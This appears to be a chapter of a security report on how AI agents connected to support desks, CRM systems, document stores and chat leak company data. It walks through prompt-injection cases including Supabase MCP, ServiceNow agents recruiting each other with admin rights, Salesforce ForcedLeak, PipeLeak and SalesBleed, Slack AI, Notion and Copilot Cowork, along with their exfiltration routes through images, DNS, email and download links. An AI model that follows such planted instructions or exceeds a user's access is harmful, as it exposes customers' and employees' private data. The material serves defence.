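Supabase acknowledges in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks leaking data, whether the database is Supabase's or anyone else's. The company objects to the suggestion that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, because the database still enforces the rules, but adds that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. The dispute is mostly about wording, since the rules remained in force but didn't apply to the assistant's key and so didn't stop the attack.

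Supabase had tried to make the model itself more resistant. Its MCP server wrapped database results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and staff tested these warnings on weaker models, which were easier to fool. They also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and Supabase concluded that such guardrails aren't enough on their own.

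Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records of real customers. It recommends using a separate development copy or anonymised records instead. Supabase admits that many people who build software by instructing an AI assistant have no development copy. They often work alone, with no security team, and change the live database directly.

A developer who only wants to check that the ticket page works can use invented tickets. This advice would have prevented the demonstration, but a company that wants a model to help its support staff can't follow it, because the staff have to answer real tickets.

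Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting. With it, the assistant could still have read the tokens but couldn't have added a message to the ticket, so the attacker would not have seen them. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. That concern is reasonable, because the tokens would still enter the context window, and another connector or an image in the answer could send them to an attacker.

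As of July 2026, the read-only setting was still optional. Supabase recommends it and includes it in the connection addresses in its dashboard and documentation, but not in the address in the setup example on the project's GitHub page. A developer who copies that address lets the assistant write data and access every project in the account.

Supabase also tells users to keep manual approval on, so that a person must accept each tool call. In the demonstration, this would have given the developer a chance to question why a request to list tickets had led to a search for tokens. But the company expects people to tire of approving calls, and it warns them to check that no part of a command is hidden off the edge of the screen.

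### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

The Supabase demonstration depended on one assistant with a very powerful key. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni described a ticket attack that worked through several agents with narrower jobs. They were part of Now Assist, a set of AI agents from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their internal help desks.

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has put them into the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task, the software looks for another that can and passes the work on. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery. AppOmni explains that three default settings make it possible: the standard models support it, agents published to the same chat channel automatically join one team, and newly published agents are visible to their team.

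Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads incident tickets and sorts them into categories. The other can read, create and update records, including tickets. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket containing instructions to copy the contents of a ticket the user wasn't allowed to open.

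| Step | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|
| The attacker files a ticket that contains planted text | The attacker's |
| An administrator uses the sorting agent, which reads the ticket | The administrator's |
| The sorting agent can't carry out the planted instructions, so the software brings in the record-management agent | The administrator's |
| The record-management agent reads the protected ticket and copies its description into the attacker's ticket | The administrator's |
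| The attacker opens their own ticket and reads the copied text | The attacker's |

The attacker stayed within their own permissions, filing a ticket and later viewing it as any employee might. The agents acted with the administrator's rights because, by default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the ticket.

The sorting agent's job was to read a ticket and choose a category, so an administrator who reviewed it alone would have found little to worry about. The danger came from the other agents on its team. Giving each agent only a few tools doesn't necessarily limit the damage. If the agents can call on each other, an attacker whose planted text reaches one of them may be able to use the tools of all of them.

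ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role, which would let an attacker return later and take data without using a model. Where the system could send email, the agents could also email the contents of records.

AppOmni doesn't report how often the attack succeeded, or any customer who lost data through it. Help desks of this kind mostly serve employees, so the attacker in the test was more like a dishonest contractor, or a criminal with a junior employee's password, than a stranger on the internet. The attack is therefore harder to start than an email attack. The other tickets are also more sensitive, because employees may write to such a desk about lost laptops, locked accounts or problems with their pay.

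### "As designed"

AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow told Costello the system was operating "as designed". The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of agents that communicate with each other, crediting AppOmni with the finding. The feature was still on by default in early 2026.

ServiceNow's position is reasonable, because the agents did what their settings allowed and a customer can change all of those settings. The attack also works only if the agents' tools can run without a person's approval, which companies choose separately for each tool. AppOmni itself attributes the problem to configuration. It advises companies to require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and to split agents into teams that each have a single job.

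The weakness in ServiceNow's position is that customers can't decide which agents should be on a team they don't know about. AppOmni says agents often end up grouped together without anyone realising. Costello told AdExchanger that companies should have to switch the feature on themselves. This seems fair, because a company that wants its agents to cooperate would lose very little by doing so. He also said only a person in the loop would fully fix the problem, and acknowledged that this would remove some of the automation customers are paying for.

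AppOmni has a commercial interest in people taking the finding seriously. On 19 November 2025, the same month it published the research, it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of attack (AppOmni, 2025). But AppOmni and ServiceNow agree on what happened, and disagree only about who should have to prevent it.

ServiceNow acted differently when AppOmni reported a more conventional flaw in the same family of products, which let an attacker impersonate a user with little more than the person's email address. ServiceNow patched it in October 2025 and, according to CyberScoop, found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. An engineer could identify and repair the check that had failed, whereas every permission check worked as intended in the planted-ticket attack, so there was no single fault to patch.

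### The reply as a way out

An attacker who opens a support ticket can read the stolen data in the ticket itself. In Supabase's case the data appeared as a new message, and in ServiceNow's as a change to the ticket's description. Any part of a ticket that the assistant can write to and the customer can see will work. Most of the email attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT, by contrast, needed some trick to get the data out, such as an image address or a link to the attacker's server.

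A ticket system can therefore supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself. The old tickets hold private data, the new ticket can carry the attacker's instructions, and the reply can send the data out. A mailbox can do this too, but the assistant usually has to send the stolen data to an address the attacker chose, which a filter or an attentive user might notice. On a support desk, the attacker is the customer who opened the ticket, so the reply goes to them anyway. Rules that block unknown addresses or outside images would let it through, because it contains only text and goes to the expected recipient.

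The attacker can also learn from each attempt because a ticket gets an answer, whereas someone who plants text in an email may never find out why it failed. If the answer is an ordinary reply about invoices, the attacker can change the wording and file another ticket. Nobody would think it odd for a customer to write several times in a week.

The simplest way to close this route is to have the model draft replies and a person send them. A support worker would probably notice a list of access tokens in an answer about invoices, but might miss another customer's telephone number, particularly late in a busy shift. The check works only if the worker reads each draft, and a company that bought the assistant to save time may not leave enough time for that.

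Many support systems also let staff write internal notes that the customer can't see. An assistant that can write only these notes could still sort and summarise tickets, but its notes couldn't pass anything to the person who filed the ticket. The company would need to check that the notes are private and that no other agent copies them into replies. The ServiceNow attack began with an agent whose only job was to sort tickets.

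The company could instead reduce what there is to steal. When the Harlow Freight employee writes about missing invoices, the assistant needs that ticket, Harlow Freight's own account and the public help pages. It rarely needs the full text of other customers' tickets. If the software restricts each search to the customer who wrote in, planted text can at most expose information about the customer it came from. The support desk could then no longer look up how staff fixed the same fault for someone else, which is one of the main reasons to connect old tickets. Staff could keep much of that benefit by writing up common solutions as help articles without the names and keys.

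## Customer records in sales systems

The Harlow Freight record in the account manager's search came from the firm's sales system, also called customer relationship management (CRM) software. Salesforce sells one of the best-known CRM systems, and thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases from it in 2025.

A CRM system stores what a company knows about its customers in linked records. Harlow Freight has an account record with its address, industry and contract dates. Each person the software firm deals with there has a contact record with a job title, email address and telephone number. The renewal has its own record with the amount, expected closing date and stage of negotiation. Salespeople add notes after calls, and might write that the customer has a cheaper offer or that its finance director is about to leave. A lead is someone who has shown interest but may not be worth pursuing.

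### What sales agents do

Qualifying leads, or deciding which ones deserve a salesperson's time, is slow work that many companies would like to automate. According to Salesforce, its lead agents watch for incoming enquiries, then handle outreach, qualification and scheduling without a person starting the process. The agent writes a first email using details in the lead's record, which Salesforce says come from web forms, events, webinars and product demonstrations. If the lead replies, the agent judges how interested they are, sends a link for booking a meeting and copies in a salesperson.

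Agents also help with existing customers. Before a call, an agent can gather the account's history, open deals and latest notes, and afterwards it can update the record. destinationCRM's *Outreach Partners with Salesforce* describes agents from the sales software company Outreach that also move deals to their next stage.

These products are becoming more independent and easier to reach from other software. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced a plugin with 37 ready-made sales skills that lets Claude work with live Salesforce data and automate updates to the pipeline, the list of deals in progress. Rijo (2026) reports in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* that Salesforce had built seven ready-made agents for sales, service, commerce and office work. Six were on general release in September, while the seventh, Hunter, which approaches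 new customers, was in a pilot until November.

### One query, thousands of records

A customer relationship management (CRM) system stores data in named fields, so a program can request a table of every open deal with its value, closing date and the customer's telephone number. This makes valuable data easier for a thief to find than in a mailbox, where they would have to search through the messages.

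In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) from Salesforce's research group built two imitation companies in Salesforce's software to test agents. The company that sold to other businesses had 29,101 records and the one that sold to consumers had 54,569, spread over 25 linked types of record. The agents could search them with a query language that picks out exact fields or with a keyword search across free text.

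Without reading any correspondence, a competitor with the table of deals could call each customer shortly before its contract ran out, and a fraudster could use the contact's name, the contract value and the salesperson's name to send a convincing false invoice.

Planted text won't necessarily extract the whole table. The query results have to fit in the context window, and an image address can carry far less text than an email. An attacker who can send out only a little text would have to pick the most valuable columns, which is easy when the fields are named.

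### How strangers write into a sales system

Only employees sign in to a sales system, but its records can contain text written by outsiders. With Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, a company puts a form on its website, and whatever a visitor types becomes a lead record. Visitors can fill in the form without signing in. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of the people who use these forms.

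Some fields on such a form are easy to protect, such as the telephone number, which needs only digits and a few symbols. The description field is harder to protect because customers need to explain what they want. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, gives its limit as 42,000 characters, or around 7,000 words. Few people asking about prices need that much space, but a shorter limit would still leave room for a malicious instruction.

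Sales systems also take in outsiders' words through emails and phone calls, and the agents in the CRMArena-Pro tests searched transcripts of both. If an agent summarises a call and saves the summary in the notes, it could copy a caller's instruction into a field that employees normally write. Anyone who later checked the instruction's source would see a colleague or a company agent as its author.

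An attacker can use email to steal customer records without entering the sales system. In 2025, the security firm Zenity built a copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Zenity emailed the copy a prompt injection, and the copy replied with customer data from Salesforce. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the reply contained complete records and that Microsoft patched the problem. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) admits an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls this one sobering.

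### ForcedLeak

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published a flaw it named ForcedLeak. The flaw affected organisations that used both Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and Web-to-Lead. Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025).

An attacker submits a form on a company's website with instructions in the description field, and Salesforce saves the text as part of a new lead. When an employee later asks Agentforce about that lead as part of normal sales work, the agent fetches the record, which puts the description in the context window along with the employee's question. The model follows the planted instructions, queries the CRM system for other data and puts the results in the address of an image. Requesting the image sends the data to an outside server.

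Salesforce allowed Agentforce to load outside content only from a list of approved domains, but the registration of one domain on the list had expired. Noma's researchers bought that domain for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Agentforce was then allowed to load content from a server they controlled.

The Hacker News reports that Aim, the firm that discovered EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of it. But EchoLeak could take only what was already in the context window, while ForcedLeak used the text in the lead form to make the agent run a new query chosen by the attacker. ForcedLeak's severity score was initially 9.1 out of 10 and later rose to 9.4.

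Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September, and Noma published its findings later that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and began to enforce its Trusted URLs setting, a list of the addresses that agents may use. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a trade site, that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". ForcedLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and the published accounts describe data that attackers could have taken but report no actual theft.

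### The same form, twice more

In April 2026, another security firm, Capsule, described an attack it called PipeLeak, which also began with text in a public lead form. This time the agent sent the data out by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the agent treated the form's contents as trusted instructions and returned lead records. One submission could send out lead records in bulk, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Capsule had a commercial interest in the research, which it published as it launched its product, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026).

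Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for agent actions that use email, according to Claw Times's summary of a VentureBeat report. The confirmation default covers more attacks than the fix, because it applies to any attempt to use planted text to make an agent send an email, whatever the wording.

Zenity reported SalesBleed to Salesforce two months later, in June 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how it worked. An outsider planted text in the web form, and an Agentforce agent later processed the lead as part of its normal work. The text made the agent query the company's accounts and collect customer names and deal sizes. The data left through DNS, the system computers use to find the server for a web address. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control,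 which it had enforced after ForcedLeak, didn't stop this. The email confirmation didn't either, because the agent didn't need to send an email.

Salesforce finished repairing the control on 18 August, and Zenity published its report on 24 September. Poireault mentions no real victims. Zenity chose to take names and deal sizes, but said it could have used its text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

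| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Noma | Capsule | Zenity |
| Made public | September 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Entry point | Public lead form | Public lead form | Public lead form |
| Way out | Image on a lapsed but approved domain | Email | DNS lookup |
| Salesforce's response | Recovered the domain and enforced the list of trusted addresses | Fixed the reported case and made human confirmation the default for email actions | Repaired the control that removes untrusted addresses |

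### What the fixes left in place

All three repairs concern what an agent can send. After each one, strangers could still write into the lead records, and Salesforce's published responses describe no new limits on what an agent could query. Salesforce had a good reason to start with outgoing data, because it could change those controls centrally without breaking any customer's website or removing records that someone's agent relied on. The drawback is that researchers found other routes, as they did with Microsoft's Copilot after EchoLeak. Broad network restrictions can close many routes at once, but an agent that writes to customers must keep at least one open.

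The repairs apply only to Agentforce, and they don't remove text that an attacker has already planted in the database. If a salesperson reads a lead containing that text through Claude or Copilot, that assistant's own rules determine which images load and which requests go out. In the Copilot Studio test, Salesforce records had already leaked through another company's agent. A company that had the form open before September 2025 should therefore check its old leads for planted text.

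ForcedLeak depended on an employee asking the agent about the lead that contained the planted text. Agents increasingly act without waiting for a person, and one that answers every enquiry as soon as it arrives reads planted text within moments, at any hour.

A company can't close the form without turning customers away. According to Salesforce Ben, the advice after ForcedLeak included strictly checking every field that outsiders control and using software to detect injected instructions. The checks would work well for telephone numbers but badly for descriptions, and detectors failed more than once during the email attacks on Copilot.

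To qualify a lead, an agent needs access only to the lead's own record, some product information and perhaps whether the company is already a customer. Ordinary software can check the customer database and pass the model a yes or a no. An agent set up this way has no query tool to misuse, so malicious text in the lead form could expose very little beyond what the person who submitted it already knew.

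Salespeople would still want a general assistant. To tell them which of this week's leads most resemble the firm's best customers, the assistant needs both sets of records in one context window. The software could leave out the description field and compare leads by industry, size and location, but the description often explains why the lead got in touch. A company that includes the description has to rely on controls over what data can leave the system.

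### Would the model refuse?

In May 2025, Huang and colleagues tested whether language model agents recognise requests for confidential business data and refuse them. Of their 4,280 queries, 3,800 covered 19 ordinary business tasks, such as routing a support case or checking a quote. The other 480 asked for things an agent should not reveal: another customer's contact details or orders, internal performance figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished prices. The agent was supposed to refuse these, and a separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether it did.

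With standard instructions, the models refused almost no confidential queries. In the tests at the imitation company that sold to businesses, each of nine models faced 240 such queries, and the one that refused most often refused seven (2.9%). The researchers then added guidelines that told the agents to decline requests for sensitive information. The table gives results for five of the models when the user made a single request. Task completion is the average score on two kinds of customer-facing work.

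| Model | Refusals, standard instructions | Refusals, with confidentiality guidelines | Task completion, standard instructions | Task completion, with confidentiality guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

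Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting confidentiality makes the agent worse at its tasks. Their figures support this better for conversations than for single requests. When the user made one request, only two of the nine models lost more than a percentage point of task completion. In longer conversations, seven of the nine did worse, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's completion rate fell from 26.1% to 15.1%. The confidentiality guidelines were also less effective in conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused 47.9% of the confidential queries, compared with 62.9% for single requests.

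An agent that failed to refuse did not necessarily leak anything, because it may, for example, have found the wrong customer's order. The judge checked whether the agent refused or showed some sign of knowing that the information was confidential, not whether the telephone number it gave was correct. The agents often made mistakes, and the best of them completed only about 58% of the ordinary tasks from a single request and about 35% in conversation.

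The study also tested only open requests from the user for confidential information, not planted text, so the refusal rates can't show how often ForcedLeak or SalesBleed would have worked. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them with much stronger ones. Salesforce published the queries and the code, so a company can repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

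The agents in the study had query tools that could reach other customers' records, so keeping those records private depended heavily on the agents refusing requests for them. A company could avoid this by limiting each search to the records of the customer who is asking, as a support desk can. Internal prices and rules would need separate protection, because they don't belong to any one customer. The simplest way to protect them is to keep them out of the data store that the customer-facing agent searches.

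## Documents and workplace chat

The pricing memo in the Harlow Freight search came from the software firm's shared documents. Companies keep such files in shared drives like SharePoint and Google Drive, in wikis (linked pages that staff write together) like Confluence and Notion, and in chat services like Slack and Teams. An assistant connected to them can search years of contracts, meeting notes, presentations and conversations at once.

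Companies connect AI assistants to their documents and chat because staff have many questions that nobody has time to research. A new salesperson may want to know why the firm stopped giving discounts to freight companies. The reason might be scattered across a 2022 presentation, a chat thread and the minutes of a meeting, and the colleague who remembered it may have left. Searching by hand could take an afternoon, so the salesperson would probably guess. An assistant can retrieve all three sources and answer in seconds.

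Chat is often the messiest of these stores. People write there much as they talk, and some paste passwords and keys into private channels so they can find them later. The security firm PromptArmor notes in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2024) that Disney, Uber and Twitter have all had leaks through Slack.

### Oversharing

People often share a document with the whole company so that no colleague has to ask for access. Over the years, many files end up open to far more people than need them, which security specialists call oversharing. Oversharing used to do less harm, because a payroll spreadsheet in an open folder was fairly safe as long as nobody came across it.

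An employee who asks an assistant what the regional managers earn may get an answer from a salary spreadsheet. Neither the employee nor the assistant has broken a rule, because the spreadsheet's permissions were already too wide.

The largest measurement of the problem comes from Varonis, the firm that found SearchLeak. Its *State of Data Security* (2025) covers 1,000 organisations and nearly 10 billion files and other items, with figures taken from risk assessments, according to the press release, *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (2025). Varonis reports that 99% of the organisations had sensitive data "dangerously exposed to AI tools", but an organisation could presumably count towards that figure with very little exposed.

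*Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security*, from CPABC, the professional body for accountants in British Columbia, cites two more figures from Varonis. In 90% of the organisations, all employees could reach some sensitive files through Microsoft 365 Copilot. On average, an organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to everyone.

A newer estimate comes from Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the security firm's assessments of hundreds of Microsoft 365 environments. In a typical one, every employee could open more than 23,000 sensitive files by default. That number is similar to Varonis's, but Varonis counted folders, which can hold many files, so the two results are further apart than they look. Cyera also found that 97% of sensitive data had no sensitivity label, the tag that some of Copilot's restrictions depend on.

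Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) found sensitive information in 57% of the records that staff had shared with their whole organisation. The security firm scanned the data of its customers in six industries between January and June 2025. It left out values below 1,000, assuming that those customers had already dealt with the problem. This exclusion would tend to raise the averages.

Concentric AI also reports that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation during a little over 3,000 interactions with users. That is nearly 1,000 records per interaction, far more than anyone could read in an answer. "Accessed" may therefore include records that Copilot only searched, so the figure is weak evidence of what employees saw.

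All three firms sell products that find or fix oversharing, and organisations that let a security firm scan their files may not be typical. The headline figures also don't separate files that are open by mistake from files that everyone needs. A price list that the whole sales team uses may count as sensitive. Still, Microsoft, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, treats oversharing as a risk in its guidance on introducing Copilot and offers administrators reports on who can open which sites and files.

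There is less evidence about actual harm. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders in the US, Canada and Europe. The sensitive information that respondents said AI had exposed included customer records. Of all respondents, 93% trusted their Microsoft 365 controls to support AI responsibly, but only 51% had reviewed those controls across the organisation after turning the AI tools on. ShareGate sells software for managing Microsoft 365, and the exposed data may never have left the company.

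Oversharing also makes theft by outsiders easier. To steal a file that only the finance director can open, an attacker has to get planted text to the finance director's assistant. If every employee can open the file, the attacker can target any employee's assistant.

### How outside text gets into internal stores

Staff bring outside text into a company's internal document store every day, by uploading a supplier's PDF, saving a customer's spreadsheet or pasting a web page into a wiki. Companies also give guest accounts to contractors and clients, who can write in the folders and channels they share. Anyone outside the company who has an editing link may also be able to change a file. Concentric AI's customers each shared an average of more than three million sensitive records with outside domains, but its report doesn't give the number of outsiders who could edit them.

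A mailbox records that a message came from outside the company, but a document store usually lists a PDF under the employee who uploaded it, even if it was written by an outsider. Text pasted from a web page likewise becomes part of a colleague's own document. An assistant that trusts internal sources and distrusts outside ones would therefore trust both the PDF and the pasted text. PDFs, like emails, can also contain hidden text that even a careful reader may miss.

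### Slack AI in 2024

Slack AI is an assistant that answers questions using a company's Slack messages. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) reports that it searched the public and private data the user could see, uploaded documents, and public channels the user had never joined.

In PromptArmor's test, an employee saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an ordinary account in the same workspace, created a public channel and planted text in it. When the employee later asked Slack AI for the key, its search retrieved both messages. The model's answer included a link with the key in its web address, and clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server. The attacker did not need access to the private channel.

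The answer cited only the employee's private channel. The attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results, so the employee would have struggled to trace the link. In a second test, Slack AI showed the user a phishing link and did cite the attacker's channel, so users couldn't rely on the citations to warn them.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in PromptArmor's video was in a public channel. Slack said that every member of a workspace can search public channels, which is "intended behavior". The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key was in a private one.

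PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch that day. Slack (2024) said the flaw could let someone with an existing account in the workspace "phish users for certain data" under very limited circumstances. The company said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attack was limited because it required a Slack account and a click. But on the day PromptArmor reported it, Slack AI started using uploaded files and connected drives in its answers. Although PromptArmor had finished its tests before this change, it expected that an attacker could now reach the assistant through a PDF without a Slack account. SC Media asked Salesforce, Slack's owner, about this possibility and received no response, according to *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

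### Notion's agents

Notion combines documents, wikis and simple databases in one workspace. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that can draft documents, update databases and work across connected services such as Gmail and Jira. The day after the release, Willison relayed a data theft demonstration by Abi Raghuram in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*.

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes how the security firm CodeIntegrity hid planted text in a PDF disguised as a customer feedback report. A user uploaded the PDF and asked the agent for a summary. The agent read a client list in the workspace and put the clients' names and the yearly revenue from each into a web address. It then passed the address to Notion's web search tool, which sent the data out.

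Notion responded within days by improving its detection of planted text, including text in attachments, and asking users for approval before an agent opened a suspicious or model-generated link. Administrators could also turn off the agents' web access. In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that no existing AI agent was secure against such attacks. The published accounts describe a demonstration and name no company that lost data.

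A second test, three months later, showed that an approval request can come too late to protect data. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a user uploads a candidate's résumé and asks for help updating a hiring tracker. Text planted in the résumé leads the agent to add an image to the tracker and put the tracker's contents into the image's address. By the time Notion asks the user whether to trust the outside site, it has saved the edit and the user's browser has requested the image, so the data leaks whatever the user answers. The stolen data included salary expectations, comments on candidates and diversity hiring goals.

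PromptArmor reported this on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that receives vulnerability reports for companies. HackerOne's staff closed the report as not applicable, and PromptArmor published it on 7 January 2026. Notion then told the researchers that the report had not reached its own team, and it had a fix in place that night.

Notion now tells users that no system protects perfectly against these attacks. It warns that its smaller models may be "more vulnerable to prompt injection" and advises people to consider whether a file comes from someone they trust before they upload it. Recruiters can't follow this advice, because most résumés come from strangers. They could choose a larger model and keep other candidates' details out of the pages the agent can open.

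### Microsoft Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. Users can add skills, which are files of instructions for particular jobs. According to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork*, the agent loads these skills from the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) describes a theft that used the employee's own account as a relay:

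1. An employee finds a skill online and adds it to Cowork. Five of its 81 lines are planted text.
2. The employee asks Cowork to review the week's work, and the agent loads the skill.
3. The agent finds the employee's recent files and gets a download link for each. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without signing in.
4. The agent sends the employee a Teams message with images in it, and the images' addresses contain the download links.
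5. When the employee opens the message, Teams requests the images, and the links reach the attacker's server.
6. The attacker downloads the files.

Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users couldn't change this. Although these messages went only to the user, opening one was enough to send data to an outside server.

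Earlier attacks could fit only a little stolen text into an image address. A download link is short enough to fit, and each link gives the attacker a whole file.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two models that Cowork was choosing between, and that model found more documents to steal. But people add a skill so that the agent will follow it, so these results are weaker evidence that the agent would obey the same lines in an ordinary shared document. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on where the planted text comes from, but it gives results only for the skill file.

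PromptArmor considers the problem a risk of the product's design, not a bug. Its account mentions no real victims and includes no reply from Microsoft about the problem, though PromptArmor did report a different flaw in Cowork to Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but staff then can't open those files in Word or Excel either. In a post of the same title on 26 May, Willison (2026) wrote that stopping agents from enabling this kind of theft was still the biggest challenge in designing them.

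### Does a large store protect itself?

In the Notion and Cowork attacks, the user gave the planted text to the agent directly. Text in a shared drive has no effect until a search retrieves it, and an assistant usually passes only a few of the best matches to the model. In a company with millions of documents, the search might therefore miss a single malicious file. Many earlier experiments couldn't show whether it would, because they put the planted text straight into the context window or had the user ask for the latest email.

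Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the argument on 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as finance, medicine and general knowledge. They took 100 questions for each collection, planted one document for each question, and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. Plain planted text never did in any collection, so the argument was right when the attacker made no extra effort.

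Chang and colleagues then made the planted text easier to find in searches that use an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search compares the question's numbers with those of every document and returns the closest documents. The researchers used an automated process to choose a few extra words that brought the planted text's numbers closer to those of an expected question. The process needed access to the embedding model but not to the other documents in the store. Several companies sell embedding models as an online service.

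In seven of the collections, adding five to ten tokens made retrieval almost certain. In two harder ones, about 15 tokens usually brought the retrieval rate above 80%. The method cost as little as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. On the finance collection, it worked almost perfectly with all eight embedding models tested, large and small.

The size of the store made no visible difference, because the planted document competed only with other documents about the same subject. In the largest collection, the attack tended to fail on questions that already had several very close matches. A company is therefore probably safest on questions that many of its documents answer well. But the half-forgotten matters that staff most want an assistant to research may have only two or three relevant documents, so planted text would face less competition.

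The method has two limits. The attacker has to guess roughly what someone will ask, although this isn't always hard, since employees at every company ask how to claim travel expenses. The email in EchoLeak covered several common subjects to match likely questions. The attacker also needs to know or guess which embedding model the company uses. When the researchers prepared text for one small model and tried it on OpenAI's, the search retrieved it only 10% of the time. Text prepared for OpenAI's model was retrieved 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

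For the attack to work, the search must retrieve the planted text, and the model must then follow the instructions in it. Chang and colleagues tested both steps on real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They chose one employee's mailbox, had a model write ten questions that the employee might often ask, and planted one email for each question. The table shows how often the strongest version of the attack achieved its goal. In every row, the search retrieved the planted email in at least 98% of runs.

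| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make a single agent give a false answer | 16% | 4% |
| Make a single agent email a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Make a single agent run a program that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| Make a team of agents run such a program | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost never ran the program when it worked alone, but it did in most trials as part of a team. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran the code never saw the email and received the code from another agent, which it treated as trustworthy. In the ServiceNow test, one agent similarly passed a planted task to another.

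Developers have since released much stronger models than these two, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would follow instructions in the planted text. The retrieval results should stay relevant for longer because they depend on the embedding model, not the model that writes the answer. A company that upgrades its assistant but keeps the same search system would still retrieve the planted text.

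Chang and colleagues also tried three defences at the search stage: rewording the question, filtering out unnatural text and masking random words. None remained effective once the attacker adapted. The researchers did not test systems that combine embeddings with ordinary keyword matching, or that use a second model to reorder the results. Both methods are common in commercial search, and the researchers acknowledge that they might weaken the attack. The near-perfect retrieval rates may therefore be lower in products that use them.

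## Logs

The support ticket about Harlow Freight's missing invoices came with a log file. A log is a running record that software keeps of its own activity, usually with one line per event. Web servers, databases and firewalls write logs, and most lines go unread until something breaks.

Suppose someone at Harlow Freight clicks the button that exports invoices and gets an error. The software firm's web server adds a line to its log. This one is invented and slightly shortened:

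`203.0.113.24 [05/Oct/2026 09:14:07] "GET /invoices/export?customer=4471&email=dana@harlowfreight.example" 500 "Firefox/150.0 (Windows)"`

| Part of the line | What it records | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.24 | The network address the request came from | The visitor's internet connection |
| 05/Oct/2026 09:14:07 | The time | The server |
| /invoices/export?customer=4471&email=… | The web address requested | **The visitor** |
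| 500 | The code for a failure inside the server | The server |
| Firefox/150.0 (Windows) | The name of the browser | **The visitor** |

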